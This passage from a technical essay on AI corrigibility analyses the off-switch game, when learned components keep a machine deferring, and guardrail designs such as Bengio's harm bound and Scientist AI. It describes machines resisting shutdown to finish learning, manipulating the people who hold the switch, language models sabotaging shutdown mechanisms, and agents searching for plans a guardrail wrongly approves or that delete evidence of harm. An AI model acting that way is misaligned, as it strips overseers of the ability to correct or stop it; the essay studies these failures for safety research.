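| Inputs the assistant is rewarded for reaching | 40% | 41% | 42% | 2% | 40% |

On familiar goals, deferring a fifth of the decisions removes most of the errors. On the kinds of goals left out, the assistant's confidence still partly predicts whether it is right, but it defers half as often as on familiar goals even though it is wrong three times as often. A stricter threshold would help a little. But with the values at the start of this section, asking is better whenever the error rate is above 10%, so the assistant should ask about all of these goals, and the developers need a way to recognize them that doesn't rely on its confidence.

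In the last row, deferring makes the remaining decisions slightly worse, so the assistant is most confident where it is most often wrong. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. Training could produce this pattern if each question reduces the assistant's reward, because the assistant then gains by ending up in situations where its confidence is high, whether or not that confidence is justified.

Deferring decisions at random leaves the error rate unchanged on average, so it gives a baseline for each row. Hathidara's results suggest a second baseline, which defers according to the number of steps taken. If deferring according to the assistant's confidence does no better than this second baseline, the confidence may only be tracking how long the task has lasted.

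Leaving out several kinds of goals in turn gives a better estimate than leaving out one, since a single omitted kind, such as bridges, may happen to resemble one the assistant trained on, such as houses. If a goal has zero probability in the assistant's prior, watching the user for longer may raise its confidence in a wrong goal, so developers should draw the curve early and late in an interaction. Language models are harder to test because even if a developer leaves legal letters out of the assistance game, the model has already read thousands of them in pretraining. Goals invented after pretraining, or private to one organization, are a fairer test of how the assistant handles something new.

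## Which parts can be learned while the off-switch result still holds

In the off-switch game, the machine compares the value of acting at once with the value of letting the person decide. An error in a learned estimate changes what the machine does only if it changes which option the machine ranks higher. How large the error must be to do that depends on the person's reliability and the machine's confidence.

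### How much human error the result tolerates

Suppose an action gains G with probability *p* and otherwise loses L. The person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is worth

*p*G − (1 − *p*)L,

and deferring is worth

*p*(1 − *e*)G − (1 − *p*)*e*L.

The difference between them is (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)L − *pe*G, the loss that the person prevents minus the gain that they block by mistake. Deferring is better when this is positive, which means

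*e* < (1 − *p*)L / (*p*G + (1 − *p*)L).

With G = 10 and L = 20, the limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being good and the person errs 5% of the time. The expected value is then 7.4 for deferring and 4 for acting. If a network estimates the chance at 99%, it calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts and gets 3.4 less per decision, on average, than it would by deferring. When the person errs 5% of the time, the network stops deferring once its estimate passes 97.4%.

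*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) allows any belief about the action's value and lets the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. G and L then stand for the average gain and the average loss. At 80% confidence, the machine still defers to someone who blocks almost half of all good actions, provided they never let a bad one through. If they let half of the bad ones through, it defers only if they block less than a quarter of the good ones.

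### The parts in turn

**Goal set.** The machine can have a reason to defer even if the true goal is missing from its set, as long as it gives some probability to a goal under which the proposed action is bad. An assistant that has never met a user who wants a greenhouse may still hesitate to knock down a wall, because some of the houses it knows about need that wall. If every goal in the set favours the action, the machine acts without deferring.

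Carey constructs such a case from a single wrong sign. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one machine out of ten, the reward formula for the risky action is mistakenly 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, always more than the safe one, so nothing the person does can change its choice. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the other cases can add at most 1.9. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it for the same reason.

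This machine has a correct prior over θ and is properly uncertain about it, but that uncertainty does not affect whether it stops. Developers who measured only its uncertainty about the goal would therefore miss the fault.

**Prior.** If the person errs 5% of the time, the machine defers when its confidence is between 9.5% and 97.4%. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it, it acts alone. A prior can therefore be badly wrong without harming this decision, as long as it doesn't push the machine's confidence above 97.4%.

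If the machine's learned model of the person overrates their reliability, the machine will still defer. A machine that believes the person never errs will expect deferring to be at least as good as acting, whatever it believes about the action, correctly or not. In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out the drawback that if the person mistakenly approves a harmful plan, the machine takes the approval as proof that the plan was good and relies on it later.

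A network trained on ordinary preference data may underrate the person's reliability, which can reverse its decision to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people look irrational when they have to choose between options they can't compare, because they may choose differently each time. Suppose someone errs on 2% of ordinary choices, but one choice in ten is between incomparable options and they pick at random. A model that assumes one option is always better will estimate their error rate at about 6.8%. At 97% confidence, the machine defers only if the error rate is no more than 5.8%, so it stops deferring to a person it should have trusted. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options.

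Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed that a robot that reads actions too literally may never become sure of the true goal. If the robot can ask questions, its remaining doubt at least gives it a reason to ask them.

**Belief update.** In the simplest game, the off switch works however the machine interprets the order. If the machine can choose whether to obey, it must treat the order as evidence. Suppose it is 80% confident that its action is good, and a person who errs 5% of the time tells it to stop. Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 17%, and it obeys. If it starts at 99%, the order lowers its confidence only to 84%. The action still has an expected value of about 5, so the machine carries on. The condition for obeying is the same as the condition for deferring, so a machine that would ignore the order also had no reason to defer.

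A network that reacts too weakly to evidence of approval asks more questions than necessary, which is annoying but safe. Counting the same evidence twice is more dangerous. If the machine is 80% confident that an action is good, the odds are 4 to 1. Evidence that multiplies those odds by four raises its confidence to 94%, and it still defers. If it counts that evidence twice, its confidence rises to 98.5%, and it acts.

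The theorem also assumes that the machine expects to benefit from what it learns. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why this assumption could fail. The machine may not value learning, or it may value learning but still not learn people's actual preferences.

**Value estimate.** Only the ratio of G to L affects the tolerated error rate, so overestimating both by the same factor does not matter. Underestimating only L lowers the rate. At 80% confidence, if the network estimates the loss from a bad action as 1 instead of 20, the tolerated error rate falls from 33% to 2.4%.

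The estimate also has to include a spread of possible values. In the running example, the average value of the action is 4. If a network outputs only that number, acting is scored at 4 and deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time at 3.8, so the network acts. With the full distribution, deferring is worth 7.4. Benavoli and colleagues therefore reject models that make only point predictions. One alternative is a Gaussian process, which gives each option a mean and a variance. The variance is usually larger for options unlike those in its data.

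The planner can be somewhat inaccurate as long as it ranks acting, deferring and stopping correctly. If it never considers asking, it won't ask, even with accurate beliefs. A more capable planner creates a different problem because it may find options the theorem leaves out.

In a variant of Carey's example, a programmer hard-codes the machine to obey a shutdown order when it reaches a certain point. The person can then tell the machine to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if another route bypasses that point, the faulty machine takes it, and the average becomes negative again. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it loses by shutting down removes the problem if taking the other route lowers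 its reward, but not if the route raises its reward even slightly.

For the off switch to work, the machine has to recognize a stop order and carry it out. Carey describes a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Because the person always seems to choose the action with that name, the machine's model predicts their choices perfectly, but the machine performs the bad version every time. If the good version is shutting down, the machine's model of the person passes every test, but the machine never shuts down.

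Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no reason to remove that module. Benavoli and colleagues would give the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task. A finite penalty for evading shutdown is not enough, because a penalty of 1,000 won't stop a machine that expects to gain 1,001 by finishing the job. In both proposals, the machine's obedience no longer comes from uncertainty about what the person wants.

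| Part | What the result needs | Harmless error | Error that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal set | A goal under which the action is bad | Missing goals, if others also count against the action | Every goal in the set favours the action |
| Prior | Confidence below the limit | Wrong proportions that stay below it | Too little weight on the goals that oppose the action |
| Human model | Roughly the person's error rate | Overrating the person, for this decision | Underrating the person |
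| Belief update | Evidence given its proper weight | Reacting too weakly to approval | Counting approval twice |
| Value estimate | The ratio of gain to loss, and the spread | Scaling both by the same factor | Underestimating the loss, or giving only an average |
| Planner | The right ranking of acting, deferring and stopping | Small errors in a clear case | Leaving out asking, or finding a way around the switch |
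| Switch | Orders that reach the machine and take effect | A short delay, if the action can wait | Misreading or blocking the order |

Developers can therefore use learned versions of the first five parts, provided that any errors are in the harmless direction. They have much less reason to do so for the last two, because a program can compare three numbers exactly and a learned switch could fail when people need it.

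### More rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and the machine loses nothing by asking the person. Freedman and Gleave relaxed both assumptions. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds, and the machine can take action A, worth −1 each time, or action B, worth 1. It proposes A in the first round, and the person tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, it would obey. But it could still gain up to 99 points from B, so it stays on and proposes B next.

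This happens because the person has only one way to reject a proposal. If they can also say "wait", they can reject A and keep the machine running. If they say "shut down" instead, the machine can infer that it has nothing better to offer, and it shuts down.

Longer games also make approval harder to give well. People misjudge long plans, and a machine that knows this gives their decisions less weight. It could ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask much more often. If each question costs *c*, the limit on the person's error rate becomes

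((1 − *p*)L − *c*) / (*p*G + (1 − *p*)L).

With *c* = 1, this reaches zero at 95% confidence, so the machine won't ask even a perfect person. Freedman and Gleave don't think this is entirely bad, since nobody would want a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug. They also observe that the machines in their examples usually fail by pausing or waiting for more information, and rarely by going ahead with the rejected action. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound, and Carey's example shows that they may not be.

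### What the person can't see

A perfectly rational person may still decide badly if the machine has information they lack. In the file-deletion game, for example, only the machine could observe which operating system its code suited. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal strategy for the machine if the person has all the machine's information, and that never asking is an optimal strategy if the machine has all the person's information.

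Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can lead the machine to ask less often, even though both changes seem like sensible remedies. This can happen because the person learns something from being asked. In the file-deletion game, the machine asks only about new code, so a person who gets a question knows that the code is new. If the person has other information, a different pattern of questions, possibly with fewer of them, may work better. Garber and colleagues found that a limited channel for messages can also reduce deference.

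With full disclosure, the machine could report whether the code was old or new, so the person could decide every case correctly and the pair would average 2 instead of 1.75. The explanation a neural assistant gives with a request therefore matters as much as the request. A misleading explanation has the same effect as an unreliable person, but the assistant's estimate of the person's error rate may not reflect it.

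### Fully updated deference

A machine that keeps observing people will usually become more confident, and the first table shows the effect of that confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* that uncertainty can't keep a machine correctable once it has learned all it expects to learn.

In his example, a machine considers three goals equally likely to be right. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that this goal is wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose pursuing the right one of the two remaining goals is worth 10, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 5. If the machine shuts down, people will achieve 7 by themselves, so shutting down is the best of these options. But the machine could also prevent the shutdown, find out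 which goal is right, and then pursue it. If finding out reduces the value by 1, this option is worth 9.

The machine can resist being switched off before it finishes learning, because it can predict that it will learn. Giving it uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because it would average over the remaining goals and pursue the average as if it were a fixed objective.

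If the goals the machine considers possible include the true one and it learns correctly, the person gets 9 instead of 7. The harm comes when the machine's belief is wrong. Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, imagines a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it asks. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Like Carey's machine, it was uncertain about something that had no bearing on whether people should stop it.

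In an exchange Alexander published, Stuart Russell replied that a machine could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If the machine's final goal were slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the best achievable outcome, they would probably be far better off with the machine than without it. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the machine should announce it and let the person object unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

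Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before the machine is certain. He expects any learning rule people can now write to settle on something far from human values. With a perfect rule, people would never need to stop the machine, but they still wouldn't be able to. Alexander did not take a side. He thought the disagreement depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong and uncorrectable model of what people want.

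A learned prior could clearly assign zero probability to a goal that never occurred in training. Russell's requirement is reasonable for a prior that someone writes down and can check, but nobody can inspect a network's weights to find every goal to which it assigns zero probability. His reply is stronger for narrow assistants. A program that builds houses in a game can spoil a house if it has a wrong belief, but it cannot stop anyone from closing the game.

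In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a correct goal wouldn't fully solve the problem. A machine that is sure it should promote human welfare has no reason to harm people, but has a reason to make them less likely to use the off switch. If 100 people control the switch of a system that serves eight billion, manipulating them affects only one in 80 million of those whose welfare counts. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses if the machine is uncertain of its goal, its uncertainty is calibrated, and people are rational enough.

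### A written rule and a network that imitates it

Suppose a program receives learned estimates of the value of acting, deferring and stopping, and always chooses the option with the highest estimate. If each estimate is within ε of the correct value, errors in two estimates can change which one is higher only if the correct values differ by at most 2ε. The program therefore defers whenever deferring is better than both alternatives by more than 2ε. In the running example the difference is 3.4, so the program still defers if each estimate is wrong by less than 1.7. When the difference is smaller than 2ε, the program may choose wrongly, but it loses at most 2ε in value.

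This guarantee requires the bound to hold in the situation the machine faces, but tests measure averages. An estimate that is exact in 9,999 situations out of 10,000 and wrong by 10 in the other has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Average errors support a weaker claim. If each estimate is wrong by 0.17 on average, the errors can reverse a gap of 3.4 in at most a tenth of situations. If some situations are up to five times as common in use as in the tests, that limit rises to half. The test averages give no limit for situations that never occurred in the tests.

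Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a bound of this kind for a different objective. It has five parts, in order of priority: deferring, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a single round, the probability that the machine breaks one of the safety requirements is at most

C · (planning error + 4 × estimation error),

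where C is smaller when the weights separate the priorities more widely. With C = 3 and perfect planning, keeping this probability below 1% requires an estimation error of about 0.0008 or less. The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, which no finite test can measure.

The multi-round version is even more restrictive. Its conditions imply a discount factor below 1/9, so a reward one step away must count for less than a ninth of an immediate one. Few useful assistants could discount future rewards that steeply. Nayebi's machine also asks permission for everything, much like the robot with the mugs, because its objective rewards deferring regardless of what it believes about the person's goal.

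Developers could instead train a network to copy the program's choices, as Laidlaw and colleagues trained the policy output of their Minecraft assistant to copy a search. The proof above relies on the program choosing the option with the highest estimate, which anyone can confirm by reading the code. Training the network shows only that it usually made the same choices as the program on the training inputs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly notes that the original theorem applies only to a machine that is already trying to optimize a person's utility, and calls building such a machine a difficult open problem.

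If the network disagrees with the program on a share δ of decisions, it will fail to defer at most δ more often than the program does on similar decisions. But this barely limits failures on rare decisions. If one training decision in 10,000 involves a stop order, a network that ignores every stop order can still agree with the program 99.99% of the time. Even infrequent disagreements also become likely over many decisions. If the network has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disagreeing on each decision, the chance of at least one disagreement in 1,000 decisions is about 63%.

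Correcting an estimate doesn't update the copy either. If developers discover that a bad action loses 20 units of utility instead of 1 and correct the estimate, the program will start deferring at the next decision, but the network will keep acting alone until someone retrains it.

Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several current language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages. Nobody had trained these models to copy an off-switch rule, so the experiments don't test imitation directly, but they do show that general training in following instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will follow an instruction to allow shutdown.

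Developers who use an imitating network should therefore test stop orders separately. If the network obeys all 3,000 of a set of independently chosen orders, they can be 95% confident that it disobeys fewer than about one in 1,000 orders of the same kind. The test doesn't establish a rate for other kinds of orders, however accurate the estimates behind the original program were.

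## Placing explicit uncertainty on top of learned models

A network that imitates a written rule may break the rule when following it matters most, so a safer design keeps the rule in code and uses the network only to supply knowledge about the world. CLIPS and GOOD do this for small tasks. Some researchers want to build far more capable systems in a similar way. Most of them want a system that avoids serious harm whether or not it learns what its user wants, which is a narrower aim than that of an assistance game.

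### A veto for every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate their approach with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the evidence. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of the danger that any member gives, that estimate can't be lower than the right one.

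In the mathematical version, a program updates the probability of each theory by Bayes' rule and discards theories that become too improbable. It then refuses any action that is too risky under any remaining theory. For example, if the limit is a 20% chance of harm and an assistant wants to delete a folder to free up space, the program refuses if the chance of harm is above 20% under even one remaining theory.

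| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is a spare copy | 60% | 1% |
| The folder holds old drafts | 30% | 2% |
| The folder is the only copy of something the user needs | 10% | 90% |

Averaged over the theories, the chance of harm is 10.2%, so a program that used the average would let the assistant delete the folder. The cautious program refuses because of the third theory.

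A number α between 0 and 1 determines which theories the program considers. The program ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. With α = 0.05, the third theory stays, because its probability of 10% is more than 5% of the combined 100%. With α = 0.2, it drops out, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is 2%, and the assistant deletes the folder.

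Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the program never underestimates the chance of harm. The proof has four steps:

1. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability. But when the data really come from that theory, one divided by its probability doesn't rise on average.
2. The chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Similarly, someone who buys a share whose price isn't expected to rise has at most a 1% chance of ever seeing it reach 100 times what they paid.
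3. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability, which is more than α.
4. All the probabilities together add up to one, so a theory with a probability above α always stays on the list, and its estimate of harm always counts.

The result holds even if the assistant's own actions affect what data it sees. It assumes that the true theory had nonzero prior probability and that the program calculates everything exactly. Designers don't have to write a safety rule, but they need data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves open how to get such data.

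A strong guarantee requires great caution. With three equally likely theories and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.0033. With a million equally likely theories and the same δ, α must be below one in 100 million, so even an extremely improbable theory can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers and 1,024 possible rules for how much each lever pays. The machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. When α was close to zero, the program blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to one, it seldom blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a program that averaged the theories. A 99% guarantee would need an α of about 0.00001 in this test, which is so low that the agent would get little done.

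Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk either. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### An agent that hands over to a mentor

To reduce the performance lost to caution, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. The idea comes from a pessimistic agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described in 2020. Their agent keeps a set of plausible world models, finds each plan's worst outcome across them, and chooses the plan whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that deleting the folder is worth 10 under the first two theories and −100 under the third, while compressing it is worth 4 under all three. The agent compresses it, because the worst outcome is then 4 rather than −100.

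A pessimistic agent would rarely explore, so it can hand control to a mentor at any step. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They also proved that an agent that is pessimistic enough is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. These results assume that the agent's models include a correct one, and that it can do calculations that no real computer could. A practical version would need a network to supply the models.

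### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, written as readable statements about causes and effects. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories, giving the most weight to short ones that explain the data well.

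Less of Scientist AI is explicitly specified than its description may suggest. Its neural networks learn to approximate the result of applying Bayes' rule, whereas a program applies the rule itself in the folder example. The explicit parts are the networks' training target, the form of the theories, and the code that decides what to do with an answer.

That code can use Scientist AI as a guardrail for another AI. It collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the chance that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

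*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design and adds a safety theorem. The predictor learns from records that distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". A language model trained on a flat-earth website learns to write like the people who wrote it. The predictor should learn that these people made certain claims, and separately estimate whether the claims are true. Its training must also never reward a prediction for what happens in the world after the prediction is released.

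Accuracy doesn't always determine which prediction to release. Suppose customers will empty their accounts if a trusted predictor gives their bank a 90% chance of failing, but leave their money alone if it gives a 2% chance. Either prediction would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to written code that people can check, so that the network can't steer events by choosing which prediction to release.

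The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm too far even behind the guardrail. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is only a few lines long because the theorem assumes that C is finite and leaves the sizes of R and C, which nobody can calculate directly, to separate arguments.

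### Programs written for one situation

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a different approach using probabilistic programs, which Russell also favours. A language model reads a description of a situation and writes a small program that models it. Standard software then does the inference.

One prototype answers questions about sports matches, such as how strong an athlete is, given the results of several races. Its language model first suggests in words what could matter, such as strength and effort, and then turns these suggestions into a program. When people added unexpected facts, such as an athlete having a stomach virus, the prototype's answers were much closer to human judgements than those of a language model alone.

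The inference can use only what the program contains. Suppose an athlete is equally likely to be strong or weak, and loses 20% of races if strong and 60% if weak. After one defeat, the chance that she is strong falls to 25%. If she was ill, and illness raises those figures to 70% and 90%, the chance is 44%. A program without a variable for illness would still give 25% and report no error. An assistant would misread its user in the same way if its program didn't include the possibility of a broken staple press.

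A developer can at least read the program and see what is missing. But the system writes a new program for every situation, so in practice another program would have to do most of the reading. Tenenbaum offers no safety theorem. He acknowledges that scale and generality remain major challenges, and that researchers wrote at least part of the code for the most accurate models of human reasoning. Agreement with human judgements is useful in a model of people, but it doesn't show that an assistant would find out what its user wants.

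### What becomes of the user's goal

| Proposal | Written procedure | Learned part | Guarantee | Role of the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bound | Bayes' rule and the veto | In practice, the probabilities of theories and of harm | No underestimate of harm, if the true theory has enough prior weight and the calculation is exact | They affect only what counts as harm |
| Pessimistic agent | Choosing the best worst case, and handing over to the mentor | In practice, the world models | Results at least as good as the mentor's in the long run, for an ideal reasoner | A reward and the mentor's example stand in for them |
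| Scientist AI | The training target, and the code that releases or blocks answers | The theories and all the probabilities | A low chance of a dangerous predictor, if C × R is small | They affect what counts as harm and which questions people ask |
| Probabilistic programs | Inference | The program for each situation | None for safety | They can be a variable in the program |

Unlike the machine in an assistance game, a guardrail has no incentive to learn what the user wants. If an assistant proposes to put a roof over the user's garden, and no plausible theory predicts harm, the guardrail allows it whether or not the user wants one.

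The guardrail also loses value when it refuses an action instead of asking the user about it. With the values from the pessimistic agent's example, deleting the folder is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, and refusing is worth 0. If asking reduces the value by 2 and the user knows what is in the folder, asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so an assistance-game player would ask. Developers could get some of this benefit by having the guardrail pass doubtful cases to a person, an option Bengio and colleagues mention in the 2025 proposal.

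Refusing can itself do harm, for example if a medical assistant withholds a warning. The 2026 theorem compares releasing a prediction with withholding it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues don't expect a perfect definition, and want the predictor to consider several interpretations of it. But people would still have to supply a good part of the values, which is also Ngo's objection to Russell.

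### The same objection, one level down

Shah's objection that training constrains only what a network does on its training inputs also applies to a network that estimates harm. If the training data include only reported harms, the network could learn to estimate the chance of a report instead of the chance of harm, and score just as well. Such a network would approve a plan that harms the user and deletes the evidence.

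An ideal Bayesian would handle this better. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that the theories "this signal means harm" and "this signal means a record of harm" make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, both stay on the list, so the program can refuse the first attempt at tampering. But this works only if the network has learned both theories.

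A veto protects the user if an improbable theory turns out to be true, but not if the network misjudges what that theory implies. In the folder example, the assistant deletes the folder if the network puts the third theory's chance of harm at 1% instead of 90%. The committee's members were separate people, but here one network may supply all the estimates, so a single fault can affect them all.

The design limits the damage because the network only outputs probabilities and other code decides what to do with them. This helps less when an agent searches for plans the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 200 harmful plans and an agent tries 500 of them, there is a 92% chance that it approves at least one, assuming independent errors. The 2024 paper lists agents that learn to exploit the estimator as an unsolved problem.

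The most important reply is that training doesn't reward Scientist AI for influencing the world. Its loss depends on a fixed set of data, so gradient descent never reinforces an answer because of what people did after reading it. This removes a source of danger, since reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 more sensitive to its grader. But the network that predicts reports learned the wrong thing without being rewarded for outcomes.

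Bengio and colleagues also accept that a hidden optimizer in the weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such networks are rare because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail made 100 mistakes about each of them. If 1% of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

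They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes may not be independent. If one network in 1,000 has a general tendency to underrate this kind of harm, and that is enough to cause all the mistakes, R is at least 0.001 however many mistakes the harm requires. With C = 100, the theorem would then allow a 10% chance of a dangerous predictor. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all overrated the same features, which shows that shared errors like this occur.

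Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim. Red-teaming would also be less informative if networks could tell when they are in training. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, discusses this possibility in its research on noise inside language models.

The rule against rewarding outcomes also restricts developers. They may add what happened after a release to later training data, but they may not choose between versions of the predictor by how well each worked in use. Companies normally choose this way, and Hadfield-Menell counted such continual adjustment as a point in favour of assistance games.

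Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to improve as computing power grows, because the training target has only one correct solution and the world model can generate as many practice examples as the available computing power allows. By contrast, they fear that more computing power helps agents trained by reinforcement learning find ways to cheat.

That is a good property, but it doesn't tell developers how close a particular network has come. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would start with theories that scientists have already proposed, but the search could still miss an important one, and a theory that nobody has found can't be used to block an action. The 2026 accuracy argument depends on the predictor becoming accurate on nearly all the questions people ask it in use. The predictor could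 still be overconfident on rare questions, and these would come up more often if an agent were looking for loopholes. Even a perfect predictor would be limited to what its data support.

**Readable hypotheses.** Scientist AI can list the statements behind an estimate, which developers can then check. Suppose it puts the chance that deleting the folder will do harm at 2%. When asked for its reasons, it gives a 90% chance that a backup exists, a 1% chance of harm if it does, and an 80% chance of harm if it doesn't. Together these figures imply an 8.9% chance of harm (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%), which contradicts the 2% estimate.

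*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of check to current language models, which aren't trained for consistency. Scientist AI's training would penalize contradictions, but a network can be consistently wrong. If it put the chance of a backup at 99%, the total would be about 1.8%, close to its direct answer, and the check would detect almost no inconsistency even if no backup existed. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may contain beliefs it can't express in statements.

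Readable theories help more against a hidden agenda in a theory than against one in the network. A theory that includes a malicious agent predicts harm, so it makes the guardrail more cautious. It also needs a longer description, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability about a thousandfold. A malicious process in the network's weights would lower the estimate of harm, making the guardrail less cautious, and it might not appear in any theory.

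### What LawZero is building

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). He told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible. The safety argument LawZero published six months later supports this less firmly. It specifies what the training data must be like but contains no finished method for preparing them, and it doesn't prove how large R is for any particular harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and notes that it doesn't cover larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents.

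According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that it can attach to existing models. The 2025 proposal is to build the first guardrails by further training an existing language model. This is a sensible way to get something useful soon, but the safety theorem wouldn't cover such a guardrail. The 2026 argument requires a predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, because language models may have picked up human goals by imitating people.

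Developers can test whether a guardrail predicts harm or only reports of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing a predictor's answers to questions about facts with its answers to questions about what people will say. For a range of plans, including some that delete the logs, developers could ask the guardrail for the chance that the user comes to harm and, separately, the chance that anyone reports it. If deleting the logs lowers both estimates, the network has probably learned to predict reports.
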